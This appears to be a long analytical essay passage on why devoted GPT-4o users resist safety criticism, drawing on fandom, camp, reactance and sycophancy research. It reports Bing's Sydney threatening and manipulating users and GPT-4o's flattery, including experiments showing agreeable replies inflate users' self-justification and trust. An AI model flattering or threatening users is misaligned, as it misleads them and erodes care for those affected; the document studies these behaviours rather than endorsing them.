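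*Oppositional loyalty as a brand identity-driven outcome* (2021), a survey of 329 members of brand communities, links opposition to rival brands with how strongly members identify with their own brand. Because the survey was done at one point in time, it can't show whether people oppose a rival because they identify with a brand, or come to identify with the brand by arguing about its rival.

#Keep4o has its own version of the PC in GPT-5 and the models that followed, which its members describe as cold. Unlike Macintosh users, they oppose products from the company that made their favourite. The comparison suggests that these users would be quick to suspect anyone who praises the newer models, and that includes a researcher who reports that GPT-5 handles crises better. To such a user, a safety finding could sound like a point scored by the other side.

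In *"It's OK if we say it, but you can't"* (2002), Matthew Hornsey and colleagues showed Australians critical remarks about Australia, attributed either to another Australian or to a foreigner. The Australians were less defensive when they thought the critic was Australian, but they received praise equally well from either. They apparently thought criticism was more constructive when it came from an insider. The difference can't be due to insiders making better arguments, because the remarks were the same.

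Users often criticize chatbots in online forums about AI. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots from 51 Reddit forums, including some devoted to a single chatbot. Users described many risks, most often that a chatbot was unreliable, and discussions of GPT models were more associated with safety and fairness problems than discussions of the others. The study shows that people can learn about a chatbot's faults from other users without reading the news. But it doesn't separate devoted users from casual ones, so it can't show that admirers accept such complaints.

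If Hornsey's finding applies to AI, a warning about GPT-4o would persuade more of its admirers if it came from one of them, and an OpenAI employee who hopes the model "dies soon" would persuade hardly anyone. People also have sensible reasons to listen to insiders, who are more likely to know the model well and less likely to despise its users. But outsiders may still be right, and the families and the clinicians who tested the model could not become members of #Keep4o just to be heard.

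### An experiment that could test the explanation

Researchers could test the identity explanation directly by adapting Cheng and colleagues' design. They would recruit regular users of several models and, a week before the experiment, measure how strongly each person identified with a favourite model. To distinguish identification from friendship or convenience, they would also need to measure affection for the model as a companion, practical dependence on it and beliefs about its safety separately.

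In the experiment, half the participants would read two reports of safety failures in their favourite model, and the other half would read the same reports about a model they didn't use. One report would be based on good comparative tests and the other on a single unverified anecdote. Before reading, half of each group would write about a value that mattered to them, and the rest would write about something neutral, such as their route to work. Everyone would then rate their own self-esteem, the quality of each report and the safety of the model.

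If the identity explanation is right, strong identifiers should feel worse about themselves after reading about their own model and should find fault even with the good report. Writing about an important value should make them judge that report more fairly. If they are defending a friend, or know the model well, the writing task should make little difference. The weak report is included because self-affirmation might make people more agreeable in general. Participants who accepted both reports after the writing task would have become less critical rather than less defensive.

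A second version could test Hornsey's finding by attributing the same report to a #Keep4o member for some participants and to an outside researcher for others. Researchers could also collect some answers in private and others in front of other users, to see how much of the defence is for an audience.

Such a study would need about 1,400 strong identifiers, with 350 in each of the four groups. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect, in which the writing task reduced participants' defensiveness about their own model by 0.3 standard deviations and did not change how they judged another model. The sample would be more than a fifth the size of Wu's entire set of #Keep4o accounts, so the researchers would have to recruit admirers of other models too. They would also have to leave out descriptions of suicide and exclude people in crisis, because the experiment tests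 whether reading criticism lowers participants' self-esteem.

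## Is the devotion ironic?

Criticism rarely bothers people who enjoy something ironically. The fans who watch *Plan 9 from Outer Space* every year, for example, already think it is incompetently made. If GPT-4o's admirers enjoyed the model this way, they should find bad news about it easy to accept.

### How do people enjoy things they think are bad?

In "Notes on 'Camp'" (1964), the American essayist Susan Sontag described camp as a taste for the exaggerated and artificial. In its purest form, camp needs something that its maker meant seriously and got wrong, so a film that sets out to be terrible is usually less satisfying. Sontag also called camp "a tender feeling", meaning that people with this taste are fond of the failure as well as amused by it.

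In 1995 the film scholar Jeffrey Sconce used the word "paracinema" for a way of watching that fans applied to monster films, government hygiene films and much else that critics ignored. These fans look for the places where a film breaks down, because there they can see how somebody made it. Bela Lugosi died before Ed Wood shot most of *Plan 9*, so Wood replaced him with a chiropractor who held a cape over his face. For a paracinema fan this is one of the best things in the film, though it may annoy a viewer who is trying to follow the story. Sconce thought such fans were also defying the taste of critics and professors, although many had enough education to become critics or professors themselves.

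Charles Allan McCoy and Roscoe Scarborough (2014) asked television viewers how they justified watching "trashy" programmes. They interviewed residents of a mid-sized city in the Mid-Atlantic region of the United States, who on average had more education and knew more about art than most Americans, according to The Society Pages. In their Conversation article, *The guilty pleasure of watching trashy TV*, the researchers report that many people found such programmes too offensive to watch. Some of the others watched ironically, laughing at the programmes and feeling superior. A teacher said that *Hoarders*, a reality show about people who can't throw things away, "makes you feel better about yourself". Viewers with a camp sensibility admired the ambition of programmes that failed badly. Others just felt guilty, including a manager who resolved never to watch *America's Next Top Model* again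 but went back to it.

The same person often switched between these attitudes. Interviews like these can show that the attitudes exist, but not how common they are among people who like bad television.

Keyvan Sarkhosh and Winfried Menninghaus (2016) surveyed fans of trash films online. Their 372 respondents were active on Facebook and trash-film forums, according to Inquirer Technology's *Intellectuals enjoy ‘trash’ films, study finds* (2016). Most agreed that "cheap" best described these films, yet the respondents overwhelmingly found them entertaining. Almost 90% were men, and they tended to be well educated and to like art cinema too, according to the Max Planck Society's *For the love of trash films* (2016). Many also wrote about the films on forums and blogs, although a survey of forum members probably overstates how sociable trash fans are. The choice of sample less easily explains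 why fans said they enjoyed films they themselves called trash.

### "She was a good Bing"

The clearest case of this attitude towards an AI system came two and a half years before #Keep4o. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft began letting some of the public use a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot soon revealed its internal codename, Sydney, to users. It also threatened people, declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and insisted that the year was still 2022. In *Bing*, Willison (2023) thought it might be one of the most "hilariously inappropriate" applications of AI so far.

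Ten days later, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. Fans protested under the hashtag #FreeSydney. PiunikaWeb (2023) collected some of their slogans, including "She was a good Bing". The slogan is written like an epitaph, but it is also a joke about the time the chatbot praised itself as "a good Bing" while wrongly correcting a user about the date.

A petition from the same month, *#FreeSydney* (2023), calls Sydney a "child like weirdo who has trouble following instructions". Its writer finds Microsoft's restrictions "understandable" but wants a version preserved for the history of the internet and AI. This is very close to what Sontag described, because the writer is fond of Sydney, admits its faults, and doesn't dispute the company's reason for acting. The petition drew 1,661 supporters, about a fourteenth as many as the main petition for GPT-4o.

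Many other complaints were not ironic. Tangermann, in *Microsoft Has “Lobotomized” Its Rebellious Bing AI*, quotes users who found the restricted chatbot almost useless for programming or detailed answers. One person who used the #FreeSydney hashtag had only just got access, so they had probably never used the original version they were demanding back.

Microsoft eventually joined in. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Free Sydney T-Shirts & Bag Screen Printing* (2023) has photographs of a Bing event in August 2023 where people could have #freesydney printed on T-shirts and tote bags. It is hard to imagine OpenAI doing the same with #Keep4o.

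### A funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet

Claude 3 Sonnet had a more elaborate send-off. Anthropic gave developers six months' notice and retired the model on 21 July 2025, according to its *Model deprecations*. An organiser who posts as @deepfates then invited people on X to a "funeral party and necromantic resurrection ritual". About 200 people, including staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, came to a warehouse in San Francisco on 2 August.

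Kylie Robison attended for WIRED magazine, and Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic retired its Claude 3 Sonnet AI* (2025) retells her account. A mannequin wrapped in gauze represented the dead model, and people laid flowers in front of it. Other mannequins stood for other Claude models. They included a headless baby, a figure with a raven perched on it and one that reminded Robison of a "decaying Mary Magdalene". On the stage, a projector showed the web page announcing the model's retirement.

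Mourners gave eulogies. "Maybe everything I am is downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet," one said, according to Platformer. An organiser called a related model, Claude 3 Opus, "magic lodged within the computer" and said it had helped her decide to move to San Francisco. At the end, people sang hymns and chanted AI-generated mock Latin to bring Claude 3 Sonnet back from the dead. @deepfates announced afterwards that the resurrection had been "a close call" but had worked, and that they had also revived an older model, Claude Instant, "on the stairs".

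The funeral's organizers presumably expected some laughter, since they included a headless baby figure. But at least some of the eulogies seem to have been sincere, and one of the hosts also worked on a service that would let people keep talking to the retired model. The humor may have helped people mourn software without feeling foolish.

The funeral also differs from trash-film fandom because the mourners made fun of the ceremony, and perhaps of themselves for holding it, rather than the model. None of the reported eulogies called Claude 3 Sonnet a bad model. #FreeSydney's supporters, by contrast, enjoyed Sydney's faults. The funeral is good evidence that AI fans can be playful, but weaker evidence that they love a model for its failures.

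Other admirers of Claude models have been entirely earnest. *A letter to Kyle Fish on the retirement of Claude 3 Sonnet* began as an email to the head of Anthropic's work on the welfare of AI models, sent days before the model's retirement. The 2026 petition *SAVE Claude Sonnet 4.5* points out that Anthropic's own researchers had identified 171 internal patterns linked to emotion concepts in that model. It argues that Anthropic should preserve the model if the research matters, or explain why it published the research if it doesn't. Anthropic's own "retirement interviews" could also be mistaken for satire, but the company conducts them before retiring a model to learn the model's perspective on being retired, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

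### Would GPT-4o's admirers want its worst version?

#Keep4o is mostly earnest. In August 2025 a Reddit post accusing OpenAI of a bait-and-switch received 10,000 upvotes, Platformer reported. Its writer said that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". The campaigners' vigil the following February, with its paper cranes, had no mock resurrection that anyone reported. Jokes may be more common in the campaign than these examples suggest, because sorting posts by what they demand, as Wu did, doesn't separate a joke from a plea.

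The April 2025 update is a rough test of whether the devotion is ironic, because GPT-4o was probably at its most exaggerated during those few days of flattery. People who enjoyed the model as camp would have loved that version. But many people who valued its warmth complained about the update, and the coalition that asked OpenAI for the weights in July 2026 wanted the version from March 2025, the month before. A coalition trying to persuade a company has good reason to ask for a more respectable version, so its choice doesn't settle what individual users enjoy. #FreeSydney's supporters, by contrast, wanted the version that misbehaved.

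Part of the explanation may be the kind of fault each chatbot had. Sydney insulted people, and its fans could share the screenshots and laugh, usually without being embarrassed themselves. GPT-4o flattered people in private, so users who laugh at the flattery have to question the praise it gave their own work, such as a novel. Time probably mattered too. The public had Sydney for ten days before Microsoft restricted it, while GPT-4o's users had well over a year, long enough for many to come to rely on it.

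Some of the people most dedicated to laughing at AI products are opponents of them. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna host a podcast named after *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television series whose characters heckle bad films. In one episode, *Like Magic Intelligence in the Cloud* (2025), they critique a promotional video about OpenAI's merger with a design firm. They and their listeners resemble McCoy and Scarborough's ironic viewers, who laugh from a position of superiority, much more than Sontag's tender ones.

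Guilt is easier to find than camp among AI users. The teenagers who called Character.AI a drug, deleted it and went back a week later were much like the manager who kept returning to *America's Next Top Model*. They admitted that something was wrong but didn't find it charming.

### What does a safety finding cost a fan?

Suppose a user reads that GPT-4o misses signs of a crisis more often than newer models do. Someone who likes the model as a lovable disaster can simply agree. Someone who trusts it as a friend may deny the finding, make excuses for the model, or accept the finding and grieve for the friend they thought they had. Some earnest users accept a criticism without joking about it or giving up the companion, as did the member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI who admitted to possible emotional dependency and didn't care. But that person was accepting a risk to themselves, which is easier than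 accepting that a companion may have helped cause a stranger's death.

Irony makes it easier for fans to accept criticism, but it doesn't make them more careful. #FreeSydney's supporters knew that the chatbot threatened users, which was much of its appeal, and many still wanted Microsoft to lift the restrictions. PiunikaWeb reported that critics responded by pointing to the chatbot's alleged threat to expose one user's personal information. A safety researcher might well prefer arguing with an earnest fan who disputes the evidence to arguing with an ironic fan who accepts it and still wants the chatbot back.

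There are also failures that hardly anyone can enjoy. It is funny when a chatbot gets the year wrong and demands an apology, but a fan who treated a transcript from the weeks before a teenager's suicide as camp would disgust most other fans. Families attribute harm of this second kind to GPT-4o, so even its more playful admirers would have to answer the accusation seriously or avoid it.

Earnest fans can use humour too. Some members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI turn outsiders' insults into jokes. Cheerfully adopting a rude name for people with AI partners makes the name hurt less and shows other members that they needn't be ashamed. Members who do this are mocking their critics without admitting that their companions flatter them or that the relationships are bad for them. They may be as devoted as members who answer the same insults with fury, so anyone who took all the jokes on the forum for camp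 would be badly misled.

### Can anyone tell who is joking?

The main objection is that irony is hard to recognise online. In February 2023 a Reddit user wrote, "Please give us a sign that you're still there, Sydney. We miss you," and the chatbot responded by offering a blog post on the theme. Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You* quotes the exchange in a mock elegy that ends with a promise never to forget Sydney. The user's plea, though, could be a joke, real sadness or both. Even the line about GPT-5 "wearing the skin of my dead friend", which reads as grief in Lai's study, would pass for dark humour under a comic picture.

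People may also joke to hide an attachment that would embarrass them. Stanoeva's *Hate Watching Trash TV* cites a critic who thought that people who claim to hate-watch bad television are deceiving themselves and really like it. Garbage Day's *Saying Goodbye To The Sydney Era Of AI* is more open about mixed feelings. It calls Sydney's threats "very funny" but describes feeling "a bit sad for it, even though I know it's not alive" after Sydney was restricted. Fans of the AI streamer Neuro-sama are also attached to the character they constantly joke about.

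This objection weakens the case for irony more than the case for earnestness. If jokes can hide attachment, some of #FreeSydney's supporters and many of the mourners in the warehouse were probably more serious than they appeared. But some #Keep4o posters have spent over a year writing petitions, collecting testimonies and trying to rebuild the model at home. A few people will do that for a joke, but they usually tell someone, so it is much less likely that thousands of posters have been secretly joking.

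## Are users rejecting the experts' verdict or the loss of a choice?

GPT-4o's admirers have campaigned in earnest for more than a year, but their motive is unclear. They may be like fans of a cult film, who prize it partly because experts look down on it. In that case, each new safety warning would make the model more precious to them. Or they may simply be customers who object to losing something they used, and who would have protested even if every expert had admired GPT-4o.

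Better safety evidence from experts won't persuade users who enjoy defying experts. Users who resent losing a choice might listen to the same evidence if nobody were using it as a reason to take the model away.

### Contempt for GPT-4o's users

GPT-4o's users met with contempt. *Your 5 is Not My 4o* (Lin, 2025), a short ethnography published at Heidelberg University a week after GPT-5's launch, describes arguments on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Many Reddit users who preferred GPT-5 praised its "hardcore skills", such as coding. They dismissed GPT-5's critics as people who used ChatGPT for conversation instead of real work, or who were "so lonely and unloved they turn to AI for companionship". In an interview on 8 August, Altman attributed the resistance to people wanting a "yes man". Lin doesn't explain how the posts were chosen, so the article shows that this contempt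 existed but not how common it was.

During the demonstration that launched GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, according to Wu. The employee who hoped in November that the model "dies soon" also called it "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behaviour didn't reliably match what people should want from it. That is a technical judgement about safety, but it came in the same sentence as a wish for the death of something some readers regarded as a friend.

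Some users rejected the standard experts used to rank the models. One poster in Lai's study didn't care whether the new model was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes". Cult film fans may similarly grant that a film fails by the critics' standards but say those are the wrong standards.

Other users accepted the standard but disputed the result. Lin found many Reddit users posting screenshots of both models' replies to show that GPT-4o had answered better. Film fans champion their favourites too, so this doesn't rule out a cult following. But these users work hard to persuade others, so other people's disdain for GPT-4o probably isn't why they like it.

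### A best-seller before it was a cause

GPT-4o's history complicates the idea that users prize it as an outsider. It was ChatGPT's default for well over a year, so people who grew fond of it then were using the same model as nearly everyone else. It was also a commercial success. Wu cites estimates that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o and reached $20.3 million that month, then a record.

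GPT-4o could still have become an outsider choice later. Jancovich argued that film fans partly construct "the mainstream" in order to oppose it. From August 2025, GPT-4o's admirers could likewise cast GPT-5 as the mainstream choice, a machine for programmers, and see themselves as the few who valued warmth. Contempt from GPT-5's supporters would have encouraged them. This may help explain why the campaign lasted and why its members came to feel like a group, but not why so many people were already attached to GPT-4o when OpenAI removed it.

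The timing of the protests also suggests that users were reacting to the loss. Posting in Wu's data surged both times OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The August 2025 surge is ambiguous because the removal, the eulogy and the "yes man" remark all came within two days. The later surge is clearer evidence because OpenAI's retirement announcement showed little contempt. It explained that newer models now had the warmth users had asked for, yet posting rose rapidly. Wu's chart marks changes to the service but not insults, so a smaller surge after the employee's post in November could be easy to miss.

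### How many posts complained about lost choice?

Lai's study of the first nine days of #Keep4o is the most direct attempt to find out what drove the protest. Two researchers read all 1,482 posts and looked for signs that the writer depended on GPT-4o. A third of the posts expressed practical dependence, attachment or both. A looser category, for posts that treated the model as more than a tool, also covered 33%.

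Many posters complained about how OpenAI had made the change. "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel," one wrote. Another called being able to pick "who I talk to" a basic right. The researchers rated each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it complained of lost choice. Figures in Lai's appendix imply that about 45% of posts were rated as containing at least a mild complaint and about 23% an explicit one. If so, more posts complained of lost choice than of lost companionship. But a post could get the mildest rating for a remark such as "without warning", which a grieving user might also make.

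Lai then asked what turned private grievances into a protest about rights. This test used a computer search of the posts for words on several lists, rather than the researchers' ratings. One list covered lost choice, with phrases ranging in strength from "suddenly changed" through "no option" to "forced" and "dictated". Another covered rights, with terms such as "democracy" and "user control", and a third covered grief and attachment, with words such as "friend" and "soul".

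| Language about lost choice | Posts | With rights language | With grief or attachment language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or mild | 1,410 | 210 (14.9%) | 192 (13.6%) |
| Explicit | 41 | 6 (14.6%) | 7 (17.1%) |
| Coercive | 31 | 16 (51.6%) | 4 (12.9%) |

Posts that described the change as coercion were more than three times as likely as the others to use the language of rights, but no more likely to express grief or attachment. Lai concludes that the sense of having no choice led people to express their grievances as claims about rights, rather than just deepening their grief. The difference appears only with the strongest language. People who wrote that they had "no option" mentioned rights no more often than people who didn't mention a lack of choice.

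This result rests on very few posts. At the usual rate, four or five of the 31 coercive posts would have contained rights language, so the finding depends on about eleven more than expected. Even if each post had a different author, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 68%. Some may share an author, since the ten busiest accounts produced 28% of all the posts and one account produced 79. A single person who habitually wrote about "forced" changes and "user rights" could account for much of the difference. Lai calls the jump suggestive, which seems right.

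The word lists may also have created part of the link. Lai describes them as mutually exclusive, but the published examples include "removed without consent" under coercion and "consent" under rights, so the computer may have counted the same phrase under both. The lists also missed almost 90% of the posts that human readers marked as complaining about lost choice, so hundreds of those posts ended up in the comparison group. Repeating the analysis with the human ratings would be a much better test, because it would include about 340 explicit or coercive complaints instead of 72.

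Even a stronger link wouldn't show that losing the choice caused the protest, because people who like to argue in political terms tend to use both "forced" and "rights." The study does make it likely that some users thought OpenAI's decision was unfair, whether or not they were also grieving.

### Which reasons did campaigners give?

Wu's much larger collection covers eight months instead of nine days. About 40% of the posts Wu could interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to its removal. A post could count towards two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

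| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust or continuity in the relationship | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o's conversational style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

No single motive dominates. Most of these reasons concern something users valued and lost, while the appeal to rights concerns how OpenAI treated them. About a third of the posts that appealed to users' rights gave no other reason, a higher proportion than for any other main category. Those writers seem to have objected because they found the treatment unfair.

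The table doesn't list "because experts dislike it" as a reason, but nobody would expect it to. Thornton's clubbers didn't say they liked a record because it raised their standing, either. Wu warns that posts show the reasons people give in public, which may not be their motives, so the table is weak evidence against a hidden taste for defiance.

Users do mention being treated with contempt, but they complain about it. The most common main topic, at 15.3% of interpretable posts, was OpenAI's conduct towards its users, including neglect, provocation and misleading statements. Among posts that objected to insulting portrayals of users, 38% also gave trust or the relationship as a reason for keeping the model. These writers sound more like people defending a bond than people who enjoy the disapproval of outsiders.

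Wu's categories don't show how often campaigners rejected experts' findings about safety, because none of them covers replies to evidence of harm. The category for opposing OpenAI's changes to the model includes complaints about "over-safety" and unnecessary warnings, so it mixes people who think the danger is imaginary with people who accept the danger but find the protection clumsy.

The percentages are also provisional. So far Wu has checked only the sorting of reasons, using 200 posts that five AI models and one person classified. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the person's agreement with the models' majority classification ranged from 0.52 for personal support to 0.80 for the lack of an alternative. The four most common reasons are within nine percentage points of one another, so more accurate sorting could easily change their order.

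### Could the restriction itself create resistance?

*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes three motives for resisting persuasion: reactance (the urge to regain a lost freedom), reluctance to change, and concern about deception. #Keep4o's members had grounds for all three, since OpenAI took away an option, disrupted their habits, and sent some of their messages to a different model without clearly showing this on screen.

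In reactance, a person perceives a threat to their freedom, then becomes angry and thinks badly of whoever is responsible. *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* notes that researchers have used the theory to explain why people resist technology that others make them use. People in this state may also want the forbidden thing more. According to the research reviewed in *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, they often view a behaviour more favourably once somebody has forbidden it, and they tend to argue against information that contradicts their views or disparage its source.

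The threat of losing a model could explain why users resist safety criticism, even if they have no desire to defy experts. In August 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, and in September it began moving sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o. After that, GPT-4o's users had good reason to hear "this model is unsafe" as "we are going to take it away". Anyone who wanted to keep the model had a motive to attack the safety claim, however good the evidence.

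If reactance were the whole explanation, the protest should have faded once OpenAI gave the choice back. Posting fell after August, but it continued and picked up again when OpenAI made further changes. This test is imperfect because OpenAI returned GPT-4o only to paying subscribers and overrode their choice in some conversations a few weeks later. Lai's results partly support the theory. Coercive language tended to appear with talk of rights, as reactance predicts. If losing GPT-4o had made people love it more, we might also expect coercive language to appear with stronger expressions of attachment. It didn't, but such an effect would be easy to miss in 31 posts.

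Reactance also can't explain why people fought for GPT-4o but not for the other models OpenAI removed just as abruptly. They evidently had to value GPT-4o before its removal could make them angry enough to organise.

Researchers could measure the effect by showing GPT-4o's users a sound safety finding and also showing half of them an announcement that the model is being withdrawn. If reactance is at work, those who read the announcement should find the same evidence less convincing. If users reject experts' findings because they come from experts, the announcement should make little difference.

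### Why didn't they just leave?

Unhappy customers can leave or complain, which Hirschman called exit and voice. He at first assumed that customers lose nothing by leaving unless they feel loyal. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), he admitted that this was too simple. A firm that has spent time and money "apprenticing" a supplier loses that investment if it switches, so it has reason to complain first.

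Hirschman thought the burden of switching was least noticeable in ordinary consumer purchases. GPT-4o is an exception, because some users had spent months learning its quirks and finding ways to work around them. They could open another chatbot in a minute, but they would have had to learn how to work with it from the beginning.

#Keep4o's members certainly used voice. Some 40% of the posts in Lai's study were replies, and almost half of those replies went to Altman or OpenAI, the people who could reverse the decision. Few posts in Wu's data were mainly about alternatives, which shows that the campaign wasn't a search for substitutes, but not that few people left. Someone who moved contentedly to Google's Gemini in August would have had little reason to go on posting under #keep4o.

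The closure of the companion app Soulmate in September 2023 shows why some people can leave and why leaving seems impossible to others. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* that users had about a week's notice. In the days before and after the shutdown, Banks asked 58 of them how they understood the loss and what they were doing about it. Most saw it as a literal or metaphorical death. They knew they had been talking to an AI, but as Banks told Scientific American, they felt that "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

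Yet most of these users coped by saving their companion's persona and recreating it on another service. Whether people tried this depended partly on what they believed the companion was. Some saw it as a personality they could describe and therefore move, while others thought it belonged to the app and died with it, so a copy on another service would be somebody else.

Lai argues that GPT-4o's admirers mostly held the second belief. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote of a companion. For this person, no competitor could offer Rui, however good its model or however careful the user's description of him. A user like this can feel they have no choice even when several excellent chatbots are available. Only OpenAI could bring Rui back, so the only option left was to pressure OpenAI.

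This fits some campaigners better than others. One poster in the same study wondered whether it was time to get used to Gemini, and others later tried to rebuild GPT-4o at home, which makes sense only if a companion can be moved to another system. People with some technical skill could also still use a version of GPT-4o through the API. Lai's claim that recreating the companion elsewhere was "not conceptually available" is therefore too strong for the campaign as a whole.

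Users who say that nothing else is equivalent to GPT-4o may be right. An OpenAI developer quoted in The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* said that a model's personality shifts with every training run because of random factors. If so, OpenAI couldn't train a new model with exactly GPT-4o's character and could only keep running the old one.

Hirschman had also assumed that protesting was a chore, but he changed his mind about this too after the American student protests that followed the 1970 invasion of Cambodia. He decided that taking part in a movement can be the next best thing to getting what it demands. That may help explain why #Keep4o outlived GPT-4o's retirement. The campaign gave people company and a purpose when they could no longer have the model, particularly those who saw the retirement as a matter of public principle. A long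 campaign is therefore weaker evidence of devotion to the model than it looks, because some members may by now be at least as attached to the campaign.

Even people who love an AI companion need the service to work, and they often complain like customers when it doesn't. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used three AI models to sort 5,504 posts from Reddit communities about companion apps, found with search terms that favoured talk of relationships. Only 45% of the posts concerned the writer's own companion. Of those, 39% were mainly about the relationship, 21% about continuity (such as changes in personality, lost memories or moving to another service) and 18% about technical matters.

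People sometimes end these relationships themselves, so they can lose a companion without losing the choice. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which found more than 80,000 posts about endings in five Reddit communities, argues that endings are often necessary and aren't harmful in themselves. It attributes the trauma to companies cutting the connection without helping users through the change or letting them end it on their own terms. If that is right, someone who deletes a companion after reading about the risks may grieve as much as a #Keep4o campaigner, but has less reason to dispute the evidence because they have no lost choice to win back.

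## What changes when the thing admired talks back?

GPT-4o wrote each reply for one person, and after an update in April 2025 ChatGPT could also draw on that person's past conversations. A film, by contrast, is the same for everyone who watches it and doesn't change because somebody loves it. Because GPT-4o's admirers received different replies, two of them could describe the model accurately and still disagree about it, whereas the sports fans Sandvoss studied saw different things in the same team.

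Arguments about a chatbot's safety are harder to settle than arguments about a film because each user has different conversations with it. Fans and critics of *Plan 9 from Outer Space* can watch the same scene together, but a GPT-4o user who sees a dangerous reply quoted in a lawsuit can search a year of their own conversations and find nothing like it.

### Why "parasocial" fits only in part

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial" in 1956 to describe how audiences felt about radio and television performers. In their account, the performer controls the relationship, and the two sides can't develop it together.

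A chatbot user can change the subject, object to an answer or ask it to behave differently, and the next reply will reflect that. Some researchers therefore find the term too narrow, according to Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. Others keep it because the software lacks human experience and agency, however intimate the conversation feels. Others prefer "artificial intimacy" or "synthetic relationality", terms for something that resembles a relationship but was designed by a company. Some study attachment or dependence without deciding whether it counts as a relationship.

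Namvarpour and colleagues identify three things that make a relationship with a chatbot seem mutual: it responds to what the user has just said, carries a history from one conversation to the next, and has a recognisable personality. They studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classed as probably written by teenagers. Writers who knew that a companion was artificial could still feel guilt, grief or a sense of obligation.

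Their list helps explain the reaction to GPT-5. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, users kept their old conversations and still got responsive replies, but the personality had changed.

In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) propose that term for relationships that mix company with practical help. They surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom used their chatbot for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Participants valued humanlike qualities, such as emotional resonance, and qualities no human has, such as constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance. They formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities. A critic who reminds such people that they are talking to software is probably telling them something they already believe.

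### A flaw that looks like good judgement

A chatbot that never loses patience with its users may also never disagree with them. Fans of a bad film can see its faults on the screen, but sycophancy is harder to notice because people who are told they are right may think they have received good advice.

A model's tendency to agree with users is a flaw that could produce loyalty. People prefer replies that agree with them, and agreement makes them trust the model more. Researchers have tested both claims. That trust may then lead people to give less weight to outside warnings, though this is an inference.

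In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two of the experiments had already appeared in their 2025 preprint. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the Reddit users.

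In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified and morally acceptable or unjustified and morally unacceptable. The table shows the estimated effect of the agreeable replies compared with the critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale for every measure except trust, which used a scale from 0 to 7.

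| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801) | Own dispute, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
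| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these effects were statistically significant. In a single live chat, the chatbot's agreement evidently changed what people thought of themselves more than what they thought of the chatbot. It made them about 25% surer that they had been right, but raised their ratings of quality and trust by only 8% or 9%.

The comparison may also exaggerate the appeal of flattery. The alternative was a model that condemned the participant, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of being condemned. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Judging from the figures, people who chatted with the critical version still rated its replies at about 5 out of 7, so many people can apparently value an adviser who tells them they were wrong.

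A friendlier tone made no significant difference to how convinced people were that they were right. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written, but it influenced their judgement just as much as the same reply labelled as human-written. Agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. In the preprint, participants called the agreeable model objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

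People may respond best to agreement that doesn't look like flattery. That would help explain why many of GPT-4o's admirers complained about the April 2025 update rather than preferring it.

Sycophancy alone also can't explain why GPT-4o has so many more devoted users than other models. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. These models included GPT-5, which members of #Keep4o call cold, and several others with no comparable following.

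### Does warmth bring agreement with it?

GPT-4o's admirers often say they want its warmth and not its flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a developer can easily separate the two. They trained five models, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, on 3,667 chatbot replies rewritten in a warmer style. The rewriting was supposed to leave the meaning unchanged.

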